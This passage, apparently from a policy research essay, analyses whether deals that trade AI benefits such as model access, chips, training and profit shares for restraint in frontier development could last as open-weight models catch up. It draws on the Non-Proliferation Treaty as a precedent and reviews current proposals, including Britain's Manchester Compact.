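| No free knowledge | 2 |

Free knowledge can make a deal easier if it is old enough, because the laggard still wants the leader's newer discoveries and the leader gains less by cheating. If it is too recent, the laggard has too little reason to accept. How recent is too recent would change with the model's parameters, and a discovery in the model doesn't correspond to any number of months. But in this example, what the leader shares must always be newer than what is free. Open-weight models trail the leading models by two to eight months, so an offer of six-month-old models could easily fail to meet this condition.

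If a company publishes only a model's weights, the leader's offer loses value, but the laggard's threat to resume racing becomes only slightly stronger. DeepSeek also described how it had trained R1, which did more to help others compete than releasing the weights alone would have.

A publisher as advanced as DeepSeek is also likely to be a competitor. Persuading one laggard to stop would then no longer ensure that the leader reaches TAI first, so the deal would be worth less to the leader too. The leader might have to make a deal with the publisher as well.

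Publication could also affect safety by narrowing the gap between rivals. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* finds that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart but take more risks when they learn they are close. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a capable and highly hostile laggard may use a technology before learning how to make it safe. The shared risk can fall if the laggard catches up on safety knowledge. Publishing safety methods might therefore reduce the danger even when publishing a more capable model would increase it.

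### Was the Non-Proliferation Treaty such a bargain?

Stafford and Trager use the NPT as their historical example. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to states without nuclear weapons. Many of those states objected to a treaty that would permanently allow only some countries to have the bomb. From the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised the draft to promise help with peaceful nuclear energy, and the UN General Assembly approved the final version in June 1968.

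Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the Goldilocks effect. Several countries were close enough to building a bomb that the superpowers were willing to offer something, while most were far enough away to find civilian help worth accepting. *Into the bargain*, a history of the treaty, also concludes that states without nuclear weapons wrote their own preferences into it.

The scholar Dane Swango denies that the NPT traded technology for restraint. *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015) gives his reasons. Article IV's promise of assistance mostly continued what the United States was already doing, and countries didn't have to join the treaty to get American help. The promise also appealed most to countries without nuclear technology, but the United States was more worried about those that already had it.

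That last point is a problem for Stafford and Trager's reading, because the countries closest to a bomb least needed the promised assistance. Swango also found no shared understanding among the negotiators that they were exchanging assistance for restraint, but he acknowledges that non-aligned states and the superpowers' allies demanded something in return for joining. The promise may therefore have helped the treaty gain approval even though the United States didn't intend to make its help conditional.

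O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, recounts that in 1969 President Nixon ordered officials not to pressure other countries into joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. American policy changed after India's nuclear test in May 1974. The United States led Italy and Japan to believe that their supply of nuclear fuel and technology depended on ratifying the treaty. Canada explicitly made uranium for Italy and reactors for South Korea conditional on ratification. Italy, Japan and South Korea all ratified within about two years of the test.

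Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, finds that after 1974 most major suppliers began to require recipients to belong to nonproliferation agreements. Her case studies suggest that offering nuclear technology was an effective way to persuade countries to join. Swango and Gibbons can both be largely right, because Swango's evidence concerns the 1960s negotiations and hers mostly concerns what suppliers did later.

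It is harder to tell how much of this was reward and how much was threat. Japan's main concern was its existing supply of civilian nuclear energy, so the United States was partly threatening to take away something Japan already had. Gibbons's later book covers Indonesia, Japan, Egypt, South Africa and Cuba. Nicholas Miller, one of its reviewers in *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024), thinks she underplays American coercion.

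Statistical studies give the bargain less support. Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Suppliers mainly used them to strengthen allies, fellow democracies and the enemies of their enemies, and he found very little sign that nonproliferation guided their choices. But an average over fifty years could hide a change after 1974, or pressure on a few important countries.

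Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* finds that transfers of sensitive nuclear technology helped nuclear weapons spread. This exposes a risk in Stafford and Trager's solution. Their deal works because the recipient can still resume the race, but the recipient may choose to do so.

The NPT also differs from the model in the leader's reasons for sharing. In the high-stakes example, the leader keeps sharing mainly because the laggard might otherwise reach TAI first. The United States faced no such risk, because it had built its bomb more than twenty years before it signed the NPT. Stafford and Trager treat the NPT case as a simpler version of the same problem, but it removes one of the leader's two reasons to share, leaving only the wish to avoid the dangers that other countries' programmes would create. The NPT is therefore better evidence that assistance can draw countries into an agreement than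 that fear of a renewed race will make a leader keep its promises.

Nuclear suppliers also had to stop one another from offering easier terms. Gavin and colleagues describe how France and West Germany used sensitive technology and looser safeguards to win export deals in the 1970s. The United States responded by helping to set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which made it harder for buyers to shop around for easier terms. Stafford and Trager recommend similar limits on the spread of dangerous AI technology, partly because such limits would preserve the value of sharing the technology. A suppliers' group for AI could limit the spread of only those weights that nobody had published yet.

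## What could a durable AI benefit-sharing agreement offer?

Whether an offer could last for years depends largely on how free models affect its value. Donated model weights lose their value when a better model becomes free to download, but donated chips become more useful because the recipient can run the new model on them. A government also has to ask whether it could withdraw the offer after a breach, whether the offer would help the recipient build something dangerous, and whether the recipient could trust the government to keep supplying what it promised.

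### Six inducements and four tests

| Inducement | Does it keep its value as models spread? | Can the supplier withdraw it after a breach? | Does it add to dangerous capability? | Can the recipient trust it to continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off transfer of weights | No, it may last only months | No | Yes, unless equivalent weights are already free | Nothing more is due |
| Hosted access to each new model after a fixed delay | Only while the delay is shorter than the lag | Yes | Somewhat, though the supplier can monitor use | Not easily |
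| Computing power and energy | Mostly | Rented computing, yes; chips and power stations, hardly | Yes, if the recipient can train large models | Yes once it owns them, not easily if it rents |
| Early defensive access and security help | Repairs last, but new flaws need new help | Future help only | Somewhat, but little if the supplier shares only fixes | Fairly well, because the supplier benefits too |
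| Training and local adaptation | Mostly | No | A little, or more if it covers frontier training | Yes, for whatever it has already received |
| Share of profits | Depends on whose profits | Future payments only | Only if the money buys computing power | Not easily, unless a third party holds the money |

Chips lose value much more slowly than weights. If the number of operations per dollar keeps doubling every two years, matching $100 million of today's chips will cost about $18 million in five years. Better algorithms also make existing chips more useful. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a threefold yearly gain for running models, and at that rate the same chips could do nine times as much work of a given quality after two years.

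A state that receives computing power could also use it to train a dangerous model. Clare and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could check for this by classifying their customers' workloads, and could reduce or withdraw access when necessary. Controls built into exported chips might do a similar job, but they need much more research. Providing electricity and internet connections carries less risk, and about a third of the world's people still lack reliable internet access.

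Security help is unusual because the supplier has its own reason to continue it. Repairing a flaw in widely used software protects the supplier as well as the recipient. Clare and colleagues compare this with the satellite-position data that the United States shares, even with China, to prevent collisions. But a supplier that would help anyway can't credibly threaten to stop, so the help is a weak reward for restraint.

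Training provides a lasting benefit only if the trained people stay. Clare and colleagues cite a finding that only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that the obstacles to benefiting from AI are much more fundamental than lack of access. It recommends that any international body set up to spread the benefits also support education, infrastructure and local businesses. Adapting models for local use also has partly lasting benefits. Engineers have to adapt each new model again, but they can reuse a good collection of text in a local language.

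Free models can make a share of AI profits less valuable by reducing those profits. The Windfall Clause, a proposal that Clare and colleagues discuss, would have AI companies promise to donate part of their profits above a very high threshold. If free models kept prices low, the companies might never reach it. Another proposal, the AI Growth Bond, would buy shares in companies throughout the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends. This is a better hedge because chipmakers earn money whether customers run open or closed models.

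### Easy to withdraw, hard to trust

A supplier that can cut off a recipient for breaking a promise can also cut it off for any other reason. For example, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 even though no customer had broken an agreement. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, describes a major panic among AI thinkers outside the United States, who urged their governments to act.

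Clare and colleagues warn that a country that plans around promised benefits can be worse off after losing them than if it had never received them. A supplier could also exploit this dependence by threatening to withdraw access unless the recipient changed an unrelated policy.

One remedy is to let someone other than the supplier decide whether a breach has occurred. The IAEA does something similar for reactor fuel. Since 2019 it has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for member states that lose their supply and can't buy fuel elsewhere. The IAEA checks whether a state qualifies, including whether it is meeting its inspection obligations, so a former supplier can't veto the sale.

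A reserve of AI models would be less useful than a reserve of uranium, because models go out of date. Suppose a trustee held the weights of each model a country was using, and handed them over if the supplier stopped the service without an independent finding of breach. If free models were four months behind, the weights would give the country an advantage for four months at most. The country would still gain time to move its services to another model. But the supplier would lose control over misuse, and the trustee would need to be beyond the reach of the supplier's government. Leading developers might worry that this would make the weights easier to steal.

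Money suits this arrangement better. A leader could deposit several years of payments with a trustee, who would pay the recipient every quarter unless an independent panel found that the recipient had broken its promise. The leader couldn't stop the payments for its own reasons.

Recipients can also reduce their dependence by using several suppliers or building models together. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could build competitive frontier models by pooling their computing power, data and researchers. Being less dependent would make recipients less vulnerable to an arbitrary cut-off, but it would also weaken a cut-off as punishment for a real breach by the same amount.

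An agreement could therefore combine different kinds of inducement. The supplier could provide power stations and training early, so that the recipient would still have them if the supplier later broke its commitments. Hosted access and quarterly payments would continue only as long as the recipient kept its own.

### What published proposals offer

Clare and colleagues compare ways of sharing resources, access and profits but do not draft an agreement. They recommend starting with low-risk help, such as digital infrastructure and AI applications for health or farming, and negotiating more ambitious schemes in a forum that includes poorer countries. A country's access to benefits could depend on whether it joins international safety efforts.

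Clare and colleagues warn that falling prices may make benefit sharing unnecessary, but they don't discuss what would happen to a promise of restraint made in exchange for a subsidy. In early 2025, they calculated that moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, or 9% of monthly GDP per person in India. If that price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues measured, the same use would cost between $1.80 and $3.60 a year later. A subsidy for it would therefore lose value as an inducement to keep the promise.

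*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and stop non-members from undercutting them. Recipients could choose from subsidised access to models, help adapting them, reserved computing capacity to run them, training and cash. Members that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

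O'Keefe worries most that a recipient might leave with the chips and weights it has received, so he wants benefits that are "robust to their defection". He also expects competition from Chinese aid with fewer conditions. He doesn't address what happens when free models catch up with the subsidised ones. His penalty would still have some force, because an expelled state could download a model but would still be short of chips. That depends on the United States and its allies continuing to dominate the chip supply chain, and he credits them with more than 90% of its value.

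*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistributing AI's economic gains with technology transfer, training and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) lists some of the practical measures, which were recommended by an expert workshop for the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026. They include computing credits, models and data in many languages, training for government teams, and patent pools, which let many users license a group of inventions together.

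Most of these would keep their value as free models improved. The workshop also proposed that the summit's signatories commit to open-weight models. This would spread benefits widely, but it couldn't reward restraint, because countries that promised nothing could download the models too. The recommendations contain no timetable for revising what should stay restricted.

In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) focus on whether recipients can trust suppliers. Four months before the American order, they told the G7 that access to AI was "fragile and reversible". They called for binding access rights, continuity clauses and jointly governed infrastructure.

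Other drafts are vaguer about benefits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would require members only to collaborate in good faith on distributing AI's benefits, so a state would accept a specific limit on its AI development without knowing what it would get in return. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends controlled transfers of computing power, algorithms, data and applications to developing countries. It cites as a precedent the technology-transfer provisions of the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Those provisions require rich countries to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the poorest members, but the companies don't have to transfer anything.

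### What governments are offering now

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes the G20 will agree on during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four principles. The first three cover human control, openness about risks, and independent checks on developers. The fourth is that the public can be confident AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

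This beneficial-use principle doesn't promise other countries models, computing power or money. In the parliamentary transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister says developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors". That would probably mean restricting some models, and the principle doesn't define who counts as a good actor.

Burnham's one practical offer was to share the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute with other countries. Help with testing models should stay valuable because every new model needs testing, and such help adds little to a recipient's ability to build one. But the offer isn't conditional on restraint, and Britain can't promise access to models that American companies control.

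The Compact will be hard to agree on. The Greek news site Enikos, citing Politico, reported that Britain has to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies on a tight timetable. The G20 agreed on principles for emerging technologies in September, but IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) describes their aims as faster innovation, investment and growth. Governments find it easier to agree on these aims than on restrictions.

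China's offers of training places, a weather-warning tool and free models are more concrete, but they don't require restraint.

American policy is closer to a conditional exchange when it involves chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended continuing to build secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop either from overtaking the United States in computing power. It also proposed offering useful AI applications so that fewer countries would seek frontier computing power of their own. Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly recommended using chips as leverage in deals with countries that side with neither Washington nor Beijing.

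The United States also created a programme, through an executive order of July 2025, to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, models and applications. The programme may make buyers depend on American technology, but it doesn't require them to give up frontier AI.

### Terms for a moving frontier

An agreement that restricts a fixed list of capabilities needs frequent revision. The parties could review the list every six months and remove any capability they didn't agree to keep. That default would prevent one government from keeping an obsolete restriction in place by refusing to negotiate. But removing a capability from the list shouldn't oblige the leader to supply it, since it might still be dangerous.

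The parties could also adjust the delay before a recipient gets each new model. If free models lag the frontier by L months and the leader promises to keep the recipient m months ahead of them, the delay D should be

D = L − m

If the agreement promises a margin of two months, the leader can delay sharing new models by two months when the lag is four months, and by six months when it is eight. If the lag falls to two months, the leader has to share new models immediately. If it falls further, even immediate access can't provide the promised margin, and the two sides have to renegotiate.

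The formula is simple, but the lag is hard to measure. Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from about two months to about eight, so the delay could be anything from zero to six months. The leader would prefer tests that showed a long lag, and the recipient would prefer tests that showed a short one. The two sides would have to choose the tests in advance, keep some unpublished, and have an independent body run them. A daily average of the lag would be fairer than a release-day figure.

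The leader could also evade the clause by delaying a model's release. Starting the clock when a developer's staff first use a model would prevent this, but inspectors would need access to company records to check the date.

Short renewable terms limit how long a recipient must keep its commitments of restraint after the offer has lost its value. However, if the agreement could lapse in any year, the recipient has a reason to keep a rival AI project ready. Each side also has less to lose by cheating as the end of a term approaches. The parties could instead sign a three-year agreement and extend it by a year every year, so that at least two years always remained. A side that wanted to leave would refuse the next extension, and both sides would have the remaining time to prepare.

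Some events should trigger renegotiation earlier. These might include the release of a free model that matches the recipient's hosted one on the agreed tests, or an interruption in supply. The threshold for an interruption matters, since a 30-day limit would have missed the 19-day withdrawal in June. The agreement also has to settle which obligations apply during the talks. The supplier gains by stalling if the recipient's restraint continues in full, while the recipient gains if it lapses at once. Suspending part of the restraint and part of the supply would give both sides a reason to finish the talks.

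### Reviews and renewal under the NPT

The NPT has two mechanisms that resemble these clauses. Article VIII provides for conferences every five years to review how the treaty is working. Article X required the members to meet 25 years after the treaty came into force and decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Several countries without nuclear weapons had been unwilling to commit permanently at the start.

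The deadline gave those countries leverage when the members met in New York in 1995. The members agreed, without a vote, to extend the treaty indefinitely as part of a package. The package also included stronger reviews, a set of disarmament goals and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. One goal was to complete a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996.

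Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it has never come into force, and the Middle Eastern zone doesn't exist. Countries without nuclear weapons can still complain at the reviews or threaten to withdraw, but they can no longer let the Non-Proliferation Treaty expire. The 2015 and 2022 review conferences both ended without an agreed final document. Recipients of AI benefits therefore have a reason to insist on repeated renewals. The same history shows leaders that countries canabide by indefinite restraint even when they are disappointed with what they got in return.

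The reviews are also a poor model for keeping technical terms up to date. They can assess how members carry out the treaty, but amending it requires the support of a majority of members, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every member then on the IAEA's board. An AI agreement could put its capability list in an annex that is easier to amend, but even that may be too slow. After the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention used a simplified procedure to add the family of chemicals used in the attack to its lists. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. That is more than three times the longest of the AI lags measured in 2026.

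### Can any conditional bargain compete with free models?

Better clauses won't help if recipients don't need what the leaders offer. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), open weights let communities in developing regions study and adapt frontier AI, encourage competition, and give more people influence over how AI develops. Benefit-sharing agreements promise much the same things, but with conditions.

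Other wealthy countries can also supply electricity and training, so the most exclusive thing the AI leaders can offer is access to their newest models a few months before the best free ones catch up. If a state loses more from restraint than it gains from those months of early access, no formula for setting delays will make the agreement last. Control over advanced chips is the main exception, though an imperfect one.

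This argument is most convincing for states that could build frontier AI themselves. A country with no prospect of doing so gives up little by promising not to, so it might accept a modest offer, but the leader also gains little from that promise.

Leaders could ask most countries to stop chip smuggling, screen orders for synthetic DNA or report serious AI incidents, which would be more useful than a promise not to train frontier models. These commitments are a relatively small burden, so security help or computing credits might be enough to persuade countries to accept them. DNA screening and incident reports also stay useful after a model has spread.

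States that could build frontier AI might still restrain themselves if their rivals did too. Free models don't reduce the value of a rival's promise to stop a dangerous project, if inspectors can check that the rival keeps it. But such a deal would have to include the countries whose companies publish the best free models, mainly China in 2026.
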